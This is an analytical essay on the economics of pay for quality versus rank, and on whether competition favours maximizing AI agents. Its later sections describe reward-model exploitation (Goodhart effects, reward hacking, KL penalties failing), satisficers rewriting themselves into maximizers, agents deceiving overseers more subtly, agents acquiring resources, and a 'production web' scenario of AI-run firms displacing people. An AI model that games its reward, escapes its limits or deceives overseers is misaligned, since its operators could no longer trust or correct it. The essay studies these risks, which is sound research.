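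| Rule | Now | Everyone improves by 10 | The result is always 98 | Rivals vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | $98 | $108 | $98 | No change |
| Square | $9,829 | $11,889 | $9,604 | No change |
| Pass mark of 90 | 70% | 88% | 100% | No change |
| Excess over 110 | $1.80 | $5.04 | $0 | No change |
| Duel | 45% | 45% | 34% | Wins with any result |
| One prize among ten | 27% | 27% | Under 0.01% | Wins with any result |

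If everyone improves by the same amount, pay stays the same only under the two rank rules. Pay rises under the excess rule because an option on one's own result also depends on absolute quality. An option is distinguished by how it treats losses.

Replacing the results with their average shows how much of the pay comes from spread. Squared pay falls by 2%, while the excess over 110 disappears. But the size of the fall depends on where the results lie. If the bold producer were paid the excess over 80 instead, the same replacement would lower average pay only from $18.84 to $18, because most results are already above 80. Comparing bad results with worse ones distinguishes an option from a quality payoff that is merely steep. Squared pay is lower for a result of 60 than for one of 75, whereas the option pays nothing for either.

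Pay can also rise when the uncertainty goes. The bold producer would always pass a mark of 90 by always delivering a 98.

A contestant without rivals wins the rank prize and may even be better off than with them. But neither a better result nor a wider spread of results then earns anything extra.

### When everyone's improvement lowers the price

If all sellers in a market improve equally, they may be no better off, even though buyers care only about quality. In the simple version of Rosen's model, where buyers' time is free, a seller who improves by 10% alone earns 21% more. But if there are many identical sellers, buyers spend a fixed total amount, and every seller improves by 10%, the price per unit of quality falls by 9%. Each seller then gives as many performances as before, at the same price per performance, and earns the same. Buyers get 10% more quality for their money. If cheaper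 quality led buyers to spend more in total, sellers would keep part of the gain.

The question about common improvement can therefore make a quality payoff look like a rank payoff. The winning margin helps distinguish them, because it affects a seller's earnings but not a tournament prize.

Removing the rivals also helps tell the sources apart. In the earlier example of two albums, the better one sold for 10 cents because the other was almost as good. Suppose instead that the better album has no rivals, and listeners will give up at most 15 cents in money and time per unit of quality. The album has a quality of 101 and takes $10 worth of each listener's time, so it can sell for $5.15. One more unit of quality would still raise the price by 15 cents.

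### Executive pay: talent or prize?

A chief executive's high salary may reflect the value of talent to a large company, or it may be the prize in a tournament. Gabaix and Landier built a quantitative model of the talent explanation in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In its basic version, an executive of talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a company of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. As in other assignment models, the best executives run the largest companies, and pay depends on the gaps in talent between executives.

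To calculate actual salaries, Gabaix and Landier needed to know how quickly company size and talent fall with rank. Large American companies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the company ranked n is 1/n times the size of the largest. Talent is not directly observable, but extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives the general form of the gaps near the top for nearly all standard distributions. With the remaining parameter chosen to fit the observed relation between pay and company size, the pay of a chief executive is proportional to

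S*^(2/3) × S^(1/3),

where S is the size of the executive's own company and S* is the size of a reference company, the 250th largest. A company eight times as large as another pays twice as much. If all companies become six times as large, pay rises sixfold, which is about what happened in the United States between 1980 and 2003.

The differences in talent implied by this model are tiny. In 2004 the 250th company was worth about $25 billion and the corresponding salary was $8.3 million. Having the best chief executive for a year at no extra cost would raise that company's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best executive earns about 530% more than number 250, a difference of roughly $44 million. The 250th company would not pay that, but the largest company is 250 times its size in the model, so the same difference in talent is worth about $1 billion there.

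The largest company doesn't have to pay $1 billion because it could hire the second-best executive instead. Suppose the best executive's talent fell to the level of number 250. Each company above that rank would have to hire the next executive down the list and would lose a little value. Autor's lecture shows that the companies' combined loss equals the executive's lost pay, which here is about $44 million. In this model, then, the private value of talent equals its social value, the total gain to everyone.

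If the $44 million were instead a tournament prize, its social value would come from the work all the candidates did to win it. The 0.016% estimate can't show which explanation is right, because Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay by assuming that companies pay for talent. Their figure also describes talent as the market perceives it, and true talent probably varies more.

Asking what happens if everyone improves equally doesn't separate the two explanations either. If all executives became more talented by the same amount, the gaps between them wouldn't change. Their pay wouldn't change either, provided the least able executive's pay depended on jobs elsewhere, and shareholders would get the whole gain. Tournament prizes would also stay the same.

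The sixfold rise in pay doesn't show which source is responsible either, because the gap between prizes in Lazear and Rosen's model is proportional to the value of a unit of output and would also grow sixfold if that value did. A better test is whether pay at one company depends on the size of others, as it should when companies bid for the same people. In data on the 1,000 largest American companies from 1992 to 2004, Gabaix and Landier found that a company twice as large paid about 29% more. When the reference company doubled in size, pay rose by about 65% at companies that had not grown themselves. This second estimate relies on changes over only about a dozen years, so something else that rose with the stock market could explain part of it.

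A more direct comparison uses luck, because a tournament needs a larger raise when luck matters more. If the raise comes from other employers' bids, it should instead be smaller, since a promotion is then weaker evidence of ability. DeVaro and Fung (2024), in *The Importance of Luck in Executive Promotion Tournaments*, tested this on the difference in base salary between chief executives and the executives below them. Overall, the difference was smaller where luck mattered more, which supports the bidding explanation, but the pattern reversed in the smallest 13% of companies and the largest 2.5%. DeVaro and Fung suggest that outsiders seldom notice executives of small companies, while executives of the very largest have few bigger companies to move to. Boards at these companies may be freer to set salaries as prizes.

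The market model also fails in some cases. Executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and pay in Japan did not keep up with the large rise in company values in the 1980s. The model did better after its publication. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17% and executive pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, and that values rose by 19% and pay by 22% over the next two years.

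Neither explanation has to account for all executive pay. *Executive Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) also considers executives' power to extract money from shareholders, and the effects of taxes, regulation and accounting rules. Competition can spread overpayment. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives doubles. Pay then rises without any executive becoming more valuable, so private and social value no longer match.

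### Patent races: whose risk is it?

A patent race combines all three sources. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model two firms that work on the same problem and produce inventions worth x₁ and x₂. Society uses only the better one, so it gets max(x₁, x₂). The firm with the better invention collects its full value, and the other firm gets nothing.

When firm 1 wins, its income has two parts:

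x₁ = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

Society gains x₁ − x₂ from firm 1's research. For society, the project is an option whose exercise price is firm 2's result. Society would have had the remaining x₂ anyway, and firm 1 takes it from firm 2 by coming first.

If both inventions improve by 10 units, the winner earns 10 more, so quality affects the payoff. If there is no rival, firm 1 always earns x₁, so higher quality still raises its expected earnings but greater spread no longer does. The reward for risk therefore comes from having a rival whose result society can use instead.

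Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which firm 2's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can choose the same kind of project or one whose result is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 6. Both projects have the same average result, and firm 1 wins half the time with either. But the riskier project raises firm 1's average income by 0.28, because its wins are worth more. Firm 2's average income falls by 0.06, because it now loses more often with its best results and wins more often with its worst. Society gains the difference, 0.22.

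So the extra risk benefits society here, but it benefits the firm that takes it more. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the firm would still choose it, and society would lose 0.03. If it cost 0.1 more, both would gain. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competition leads to excessive risk in this sense when the likelihood of higher results does not fall too fast.

Their result compares projects with the same average. The steady and bold producers show what can happen when risk also lowers the average. In the table, firm 2 always has the steady project.

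| Firm 1's project | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Society gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 100, standard deviation 5 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 102.8 |
| Average 100, standard deviation 15 | 55.7 | 50.6 | 106.3 |
| Average 98, standard deviation 15 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 105.4 |

As in Dasgupta and Maskin's example, firm 1 gains more than society does when it adds spread without lowering its average. But if the bold project is the only alternative to the steady one, firm 1 keeps the steady one, although society would be 2.5 units better off if it switched. When firm 1's average falls from 100 to 98, society loses only 1 unit, since it can often use firm 2's invention instead. Firm 1 loses about 6 units, 5 of which go to firm 2. This agrees with another of Dasgupta and Maskin's results, that competing firms spend too much on raising their average.

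Competition can make a firm too cautious even when its options have the same average result. Suppose firm 2's result is 4 nine times in ten and 6 otherwise. Firm 1 can have a certain 5, or an even chance of 3 or 7. The gamble raises society's average from 5.1 to 5.6 but lowers firm 1's average income from 4.5 to 3.5, because firm 1 gives up many narrow wins of 5 against 4.

The shape of the distribution therefore matters. *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (De Meza and Klette, 1986) found that when invention times are symmetric around their average, a winner-take-all race can't lead to less risk-taking than is best for society and may lead to more. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) concluded that the difference between private and social choices depends on the distribution's skewness, or how lopsided it is.

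Firms may also choose projects that are too similar. If a firm tries a different approach from its rival, the rival is more likely to succeed when the firm fails. Society benefits from this insurance, but the firm earns nothing from its rival's success. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that competition leads to too much duplication, whereas in Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's model, similarity as such matters to neither firms nor society.

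Dasgupta and Maskin's results on risk all assume that the winner collects the full social value of the invention. If the winner's patent captures only half of that value, firm 1's gain from the riskier project in their example falls from 0.28 to 0.14, while society's gain stays at 0.22. The firm would then refuse to pay an extra 0.2 for the riskier project, even though society would gain more than that.

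## Does paying for quality call for a maximizing agent?

The case for putting a maximizing agent on work that pays for quality rests on four premises:

1. The work pays convexly for absolute quality.
2. More optimization keeps raising quality fast enough to be worth its cost.
3. The measure that the agent optimizes still tracks quality among the very best results.
4. A limited-ambition agent can't reach the same level.

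If one of them fails, the employer may have little to gain from an agent that never stops.

For many kinds of work, pay is not convex in quality. For example, once a tax return is correct, further effort adds nothing to its value. Even in Rosen's model, pay is convex only if better sellers can serve more buyers.

Whether pay is convex also depends on the scale used to measure quality, as Autor pointed out about talent. The employer cares about how pay rises with effort, which depends on the first two premises together.

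### Does more search keep paying?

In the simplest model of optimization, best-of-n, an agent draws n candidate results and keeps the best. The table shows the average quality of the best candidate under two distributions. The first is a bell curve, with quality measured in standard deviations above the average. The second is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result exceeds x is x^(−α) for any x above 1. With α at 1.5, one result in 32 exceeds 10 and one in 1,000 exceeds 100.

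| Candidates | Bell curve: average best | Bell curve: average square of the best | Pareto: average best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.5 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.6 | 268 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 14.9 | 1,243 |

Pay can be convex in quality and still strongly concave in effort. If quality follows a bell curve, the quality of the best of n candidates grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so pay equal to quality squared grows only like ln n. Going from 10 candidates to 100 takes 90 more and adds 3.8 to pay, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more and adds 4.3.

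With a Pareto tail, the best of n results grows like n^(1/α) and its square like n^(2/α), which grows faster than n when α is below 2. If α is 1.5, ten times as many candidates make the typical best result 4.6 times as good and its square about 22 times as large. But when α is below 2, the average square is infinite even for a single candidate, because the rarest results are so large. No market can pay an infinite average, so pay has to level off somewhere.

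As long as average pay is finite, each additional independent candidate adds less to it than the one before, however steep the pay rule. This is because a new candidate adds pay only by beating the best result so far, which can only rise. A heavy tail makes the decline much slower. Suppose pay equals quality, each candidate costs 0.1 in the table's units, and the employer must choose the number of candidates in advance. The employer should pay for 6 candidates from the bell curve, but about 5,700 from the Pareto distribution.

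Economists who study growth face a similar problem, since an economy needs only the best technique it has found. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as drawing new techniques from a distribution, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. In this model, if the number of draws grows at a steady percentage rate, productivity can too, but only if the distribution has a Pareto tail.

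*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that thinner tails are enough if the number of candidates grows much faster. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K whatever the distribution, and the tail's shape determines the size of the improvement. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so 20 ingredients make over a million. If researchers can find the best of these recipes, and quality follows a bell curve, pay proportional to the square of quality grows in proportion to N. With only N separate candidates, it would grow like ln N.

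Returns to search therefore diminish quickly for an agent that tests candidates one at a time, but perhaps not for one that can rule out most combinations by reasoning. Jones assumes that adding an ingredient reveals how good all the new recipes are. An agent that learns from earlier attempts can also improve the distribution it draws from, which best-of-n treats as fixed.

For technology as a whole, the evidence favors thin tails. A constant flow of records is enough for steady growth if the tail is Pareto, because each record is a large improvement, but the flow has to keep rising if the tail is thin, because the improvements are small. Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold, but Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially.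 Particular kinds of work may still have heavier tails.

Searching also takes time away from using what one has found. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, model an agent that tries a new strategy in each period until one meets its threshold, then keeps that strategy until time runs out. They prove that the best threshold is above the average reward but finite, and that it rises with the time available. An agent that is never satisfied earns only the average, because it never keeps a good strategy.

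With 100 periods and rewards that follow a bell curve, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the agent earns 1.66 standard deviations above the average per period. A threshold one standard deviation too low reduces this to 1.17, and a threshold one standard deviation too high reduces it to 0.58. Landgren and colleagues conclude that an agent unsure of the distribution should set a lower threshold. Convex pay raises the best threshold only slightly, to about 1.65 if results average five standard deviations above zero and pay is their square.

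This fits Weitzman's finding that the best search stops once it finds an option above a threshold. But the agent in the model has to bear the results of each strategy it tries. A company that can test a thousand designs on a computer before building one doesn't have that reason to stop early.

### When the measure stops tracking quality

An agent can only optimize something it can measure, such as a test score or a customer's rating. Suppose the measure is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates then has an average true quality 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 under a perfect measure. The error reduces the gain by 29%, but in this model choosing the top scorer from a larger pool always raises the average true quality of the candidate chosen.

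Rare, very large errors are more damaging. Suppose the score is exact except for one candidate in 1,000, whose score is huge regardless of its quality. The highest scorer's quality then averages 1.52 standard deviations above the mean among 10 candidates and 2.27 among 100. Among 1,000 candidates it falls to 1.19, because the highest score is usually false. Among 10,000 it is almost zero, about the same as for a candidate picked at random.

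Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They consider the average quality of candidates whose measured score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, much heavier than that of quality, this average falls back to that of ordinary candidates, because a very high score then almost always results from an enormous error. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, the average rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

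A heavy tail can support the second premise if it belongs to the quality, or undermine the third if it belongs to the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. The case for a maximizing agent is strongest for work in which a few results are far better than the rest and are easy to recognize.

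Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, but found only modest scores. Yet earlier experiments had shown that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because a reward model's errors depend on the answer's quality, since whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make the answer bad.

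Their proof that optimization works with thin-tailed errors doesn't cover that case, and they give an example in which optimization fails. In the example, quality follows a bell curve. The score is exact for very good and very bad candidates, but middling candidates get large, thin-tailed errors that average zero. The highest scores then go to middling candidates with lucky errors, and the average quality of the top scorers tends to zero.

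Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more systematically. When quality and error follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising under optimization whatever the correlation between them. The score becomes an ever worse guide to differences among the top candidates, but this does no harm. They also constructed a case in which large errors go with poor quality and the error has a heavy tail. In that case, optimization drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. The weight of the tail alone therefore doesn't predict how much damage optimization does.

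For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones vary more, a larger n helps at first and then hurts. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

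n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, n* is only about 7, but if it is 1.25, n* is almost 3,000. A small improvement in a scoring system can make it worthwhile to draw many more candidates. Yano and colleagues also propose estimating n* from the scores alone, by assuming that they form two overlapping bell curves and that the higher-scoring curve belongs to the correct answers. The agent then stops drawing when further candidates seem likely to hurt.

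The tail of the scores also depends on their scale. Raising every positive score to the eighth power makes the tail much heavier but doesn't change which candidate comes first. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore measures how true quality relates to a candidate's rank within the pool, which stays the same when the scale is stretched. However, this requires a sample of candidates whose true quality is known. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses only the scores, and selects more or less aggressively depending on the shape of their tail.

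The scale does matter when developers use the scores to train a model. To keep training from exploiting errors in the scores, they usually penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes each output than the original did. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty doesn't work when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose scores follow the Pareto distribution above, whose average is 3. Raising the chance of a score above one million from one in a billion to one in 100,000 lifts the average score by about 30. The KL divergence is less than 0.0001, because the model behaves as before nearly all the time.

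In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the likelihood of any output. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. They then trained a small language model on scores deliberately stretched to create a heavy tail, and judged it with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but were much more stable under the Rényi penalty. They also show that best-of-n limits the growth of the average score. But their proof concerns the measured score, and true quality can fall while that score rises slowly.

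### How much a limited agent gives up

A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of ordinary actions, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. When q is 1%, the average harm is therefore at most 100 times that of ordinary actions, even counting harm that nobody thought to measure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. A maximizer does not account for whether it might accidentally cause a crash. If an ordinary trade does one cent of damage to others on average, a quantilizer with q at 1% does at most $1 of damage per trade on average. With q at 10%, the limit is 10 cents.

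The next table compares the quality that different agents achieve when they measure it perfectly.

| How the agent chooses | Bell curve | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Most that an action's chance can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary action | 0 | 3 | no change |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 58 | 100 times |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.7 | 65 | 100 times |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 1,240 | 10,000 times |
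| Random pick from the top 0.01% | 4.0 | 1,390 | 10,000 times |

If quality follows a bell curve, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% gives up fairly little pay. When quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 and pay is the square of quality, the best of 10,000 earns a third more than the quantilizer. With the Pareto distribution and pay equal to quality, the best earns 19 times as much as the quantilizer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* forecasts that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, which is far more plausible for work whose quality has a heavy tail.

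Best-of-n is itself a limited form of optimization. Drawing 100 candidates and keeping the best can't make any action more than 100 times as likely, and a quantilizer with the same limit does slightly better. An employer who needs the quality that comes from 10,000 draws can get it by making q smaller, but this weakens the guarantee about harm. The choice is therefore mainly about how much protection to give up for more quality, and less about which kind of agent to use.

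The quantilizer can outperform a maximizer when the measure is flawed. In the example where one candidate in 1,000 has a false score, false scores make up a tenth of the top 1%. A random pick from the top 1% has an average quality of 2.4 standard deviations, while the highest scorer's average quality never exceeds 2.3, however many candidates there are. An employer paid for true quality would earn more with the quantilizer here, and convex pay would not by itself change that.

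Quantilizers have other weaknesses. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of ordinary actions would come from. If no ordinary chemist would propose the winning molecule, the top 1% of ordinary proposals doesn't contain it. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that picks separately from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but then the agent needs a trusted distribution of plans.

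### Raising the target

An employer who wants better results from a satisficer can set a higher target. If quality follows a bell curve, a satisficer that seeks a result at least 3 standard deviations above the mean needs about 740 candidates on average. With a target of 4, it needs about 31,600, and the result it accepts averages 4.2. An agent that always draws 31,600 candidates and keeps the best averages only about 4.1, because it can't stop early when lucky.

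To set a useful target, the employer has to know roughly what is possible. A target of 6 would take about a billion candidates, while a target of 2 would leave most of the agent's ability unused. A high target also doesn't protect against a flawed measure. Kwa and colleagues note that their result about candidates above a rising level could describe a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions. If the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the target far enough brings quality back to the ordinary level, as maximizing does.

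A satisficer with a high target may also be less limited than it seems. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent able to change itself can easily meet almost any target by turning itself into a maximizer. Because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected score, its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. Armstrong concludes that unless designers can rule out every version of this move, they should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

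A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. To raise that to 9, she has to become a maximizer before the toss, so that she will hold out for 10 if she wins.

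Other commenters objected that Sally only needs to choose a whole strategy in advance, such as refusing the 9, and keep to it. Armstrong accepted that such an agent wouldn't have to rewrite itself, but said it would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. It might also rewrite itself as a precaution if it couldn't work out every strategy ahead of time. Another objection was that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so the agent's goal doesn't rule it out.

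The example depends on the target being the highest value any strategy can reach. If Sally wanted an expected 8.5, she could stay as she is. A modest target leaves many acceptable plans, and Armstrong's argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is one of them. But an employer in a market with convex pay has a reason to set the target close to the limit, where few other plans are acceptable. A satisficer may then perform as well as a maximizer, which contradicts the fourth premise, but it also loses much of its safety advantage.

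A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem. *Mild optimization* explains that a quantilizer is not indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer or building one. Either step would concentrate its choice on a few extreme outcomes, which its selection rule is meant to prevent.

### Maximizing within a bounded scope

Even if all four premises hold, they call for an agent that maximizes the quality of the work, and it doesn't have to pursue anything else. A chess program searches for the strongest move it can find and doesn't stop at a good one. But it considers only legal moves, so it doesn't try to hack its opponent's computer or distract the other player. This restriction doesn't weaken its play, and chess programs are far better than any human.

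The same design could work for other jobs. A programming agent could care only about the quality of its code and have no use for money or power beyond the task. A trading agent could make the same trades as a profit-maximizing trader when they are legal, and otherwise make none. Its developers might first train an unrestricted trader, then train a second agent to imitate it except where it would break the law. The second training run would be expensive but not prohibitive. Employers would also have reason to want such limits, because an agent with access to a company's accounts can do great damage just by malfunctioning.

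Some experimental evidence supports limiting an agent's scope in time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents using an overseer's approval of each step in place of rewards for later outcomes. These agents avoided forms of reward hacking that take several steps, including in a programming task.

How much an employer loses by limiting an agent's scope again depends on the tail of the quality distribution. An agent allowed to acquire ten times the computing power might search 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000. The best candidate would then be only 14% better with a bell curve, but 4.6 times as good with the Pareto distribution. In the Pareto case, an employer paid for quality has a strong reason to let the agent gather resources, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

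Chess also has an exact list of legal moves, and most work doesn't. It is much easier to tell whether a trader made money today than whether the trades were lawful, which a court may take years to decide. The people or systems that judge the agent's behavior may not notice when it breaks a rule such as "don't deceive us." Training it on the clearest signs of deception could teach it to deceive more subtly.

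These difficulties grow as agents become more capable. An unrestricted agent that is much more capable than its developers could be dangerous before they have trained the restricted copy. People may also hand over decisions too broad for an agent with a narrow scope, such as how to run a whole company. If AI systems take over AI research, they may produce new kinds of agents that existing training methods don't work on, and developers who believe they are in a race may go ahead without checking whether the methods still work.

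## What competition for rank asks of AI agents

Pay based on rank doesn't rise with the winning margin, so if the best rival scores 7, an agent that stops at 7.1 earns as much as one that goes on to 10. A satisficer with a threshold just above the best rival's score therefore earns as much as a maximizer, and it uses fewer resources if further search requires any.

Firms seldom know their rivals' results in advance, so they need a margin. The table shows how good a result has to be to win 99% of the time. The rivals' results follow either a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, or the Pareto distribution from the previous section, with an average of 3.

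| Number of rivals | Bell curve | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 22 |
| 9 | 115 | 93 |
| 99 | 119 | 460 |

If results follow a bell curve, a firm facing 99 rivals needs only a slightly better result to win than it would against one rival. If they have a Pareto tail, it needs a result about 20 times as good, so even narrowly beating the rivals can require a very high level. But the target is finite in both cases. An agent that already wins 99% of the time can raise its expected winnings by at most 1% of the prize, however much it improves.

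When the tail is thin, even a much larger prize raises the best quality target only slightly. Suppose a firm faces one rival from the bell curve and pays $1 for each unit of quality. Increasing the prize from $1,000 to $100,000 raises the firm's best target from about 115 to about 121. Against a single Pareto rival, the same increase raises it from 19 to 118.

The employer should give the agent a target result rather than just the goal of winning. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning could spend any amount to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%.

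### When rivals raise their targets

Rivals competing for rank can keep raising their targets to beat each other. Suppose a $100 prize goes to the better of two results, luck plays no part, and each unit of quality costs $1. If one firm aims for a quality of 10, the other does best to aim for 11, so the first moves to 12, and so on. Each target is finite, but a rival can soon beat it. A firm that keeps raising its satisficer's target may therefore end up behaving much like a firm that used a maximizing agent from the start.

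The escalation has a limit, because no firm gains by spending more than $100 to win $100. When luck also affects who wins, it can stop much earlier. In the example based on Lazear and Rosen's tournament, with prizes of $1.89 and $0.11, suppose one contestant invests 0.5. The other's best response is to invest 0.87, the first's best response to that is 0.99, and the two settle at 1. Beyond that point, more investment costs more than it adds to expected winnings, so an agent that kept going would lose its employer money.

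When technology gets cheaper, both contestants settle at a higher level of investment. If every level of investment became a fifth cheaper and the prizes stayed the same, both would invest 1.25. Each would then spend about $0.63 instead of $0.50 and still win only half the time. As AI makes good results cheaper, firms in such a contest have to keep raising their targets, although at any given time improvement beyond a certain level doesn't pay.

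A moving target is a reason to want agents whose targets are easy to revise. It is a reason to want maximizing agents only if targets are slow to revise or the best target is close to the limit of what is possible. Near that limit, a satisficer also loses much of its safety advantage.

### Why neither firm limits itself alone

Suppose two firms compete for a $100 contract. The buyer chooses the better result, or tosses a coin if the results are equal. A limited-ambition agent delivers a result of quality 9, while a maximizing agent delivers a 10 but causes accidents that cost its owner $10 on average. The table shows what one firm earns.

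| | Rival's agent is limited | Rival's agent maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's agent is limited | $50 | $0 |
| Firm's agent maximizes | $90 | $40 |

Each firm earns $40 more with a maximizing agent, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use one and earn $40 each, although they would earn $50 each if a rule bound them both to limited-ambition agents. A fine of more than $40 for using a maximizing agent would be enough to make both switch. Both firms should welcome the fine, since they would earn more and neither would have to pay it.

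The firms welcome the rule because a common limit doesn't change who wins. If buyers instead paid each firm $20 more for a 10 than for a 9, the rule would cost each firm $20 in revenue and save it only $10 in accidents. Firms paid for absolute quality therefore have more reason to resist such limits. The buyer loses something under the rule, because the winning result is a 9 instead of a 10.

The dilemma depends on how accurately the contest ranks results. If luck with a standard deviation of 5 affects each firm's result, a lead of one unit wins only 56% of the time. A maximizing agent then adds about $6 to expected revenue and $10 to costs, so both firms choose limited-ambition agents without a rule requiring it. Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse because the firms ignore it.

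### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (summarized in UChicago Harris, 2026), models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. This is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development could cause a catastrophe. A firm can't spend on safety what it spends on speed, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

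As more firms enter, each shifts more of its resources from safety to speed, so development is faster and a catastrophe more likely. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe.

In this model a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to limit itself, because its rivals then slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This can't happen in the game with two kinds of agent, where a firm can't slow down a little, but it can in the tournament example. If one contestant could visibly bind itself to invest only 0.5, the other would invest 0.87 instead of 1. The first would then earn $0.52 on average instead of $0.50, and the second $0.98. Most of the benefit goes to the rival, and a firm that could secretly break its promise would do so.

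In the model, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, because they can spend more on safety without falling behind. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers therefore suggest both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that puts safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, so even a firm in a hurry would have reason to do it. The model is about how carefully firms develop AI, so it supports the worry about maximizing agents only if limiting an agent's ambition slows a firm down.

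### Does competition select for agents that value production?

Competition that lasts for decades might also determine which kinds of agents survive. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an imaginary "production web" of companies that hand over management to AI because automated companies make deals faster. They come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and electricity, until they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't. Critch thinks the main cause is the pressure to produce, which acts on every company whatever its AI is like.

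Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their users want), replied that this pressure explains why companies produce and invest a lot, but not what they do with the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but it would then use its wealth for their benefit. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI would work to secure them. Christiano argued that an agent that values production for its own sake would most likely exist because someone who wanted production as a means had delegated to a badly aligned system, which he considers an ordinary alignment failure.

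Critch answered that agents that seek only more resources tend to beat agents that want something else. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows 10% a year, while another pays its owners enough to reduce its growth to 9%. After 50 years the first company is 58% larger, and after 500 years it is 96 times as large. But the second company still grows 74-fold in the first 50 years. It eventually disappears if only relative size matters, perhaps because large companies can take what small ones own, but its owners become very rich if its property is secure.

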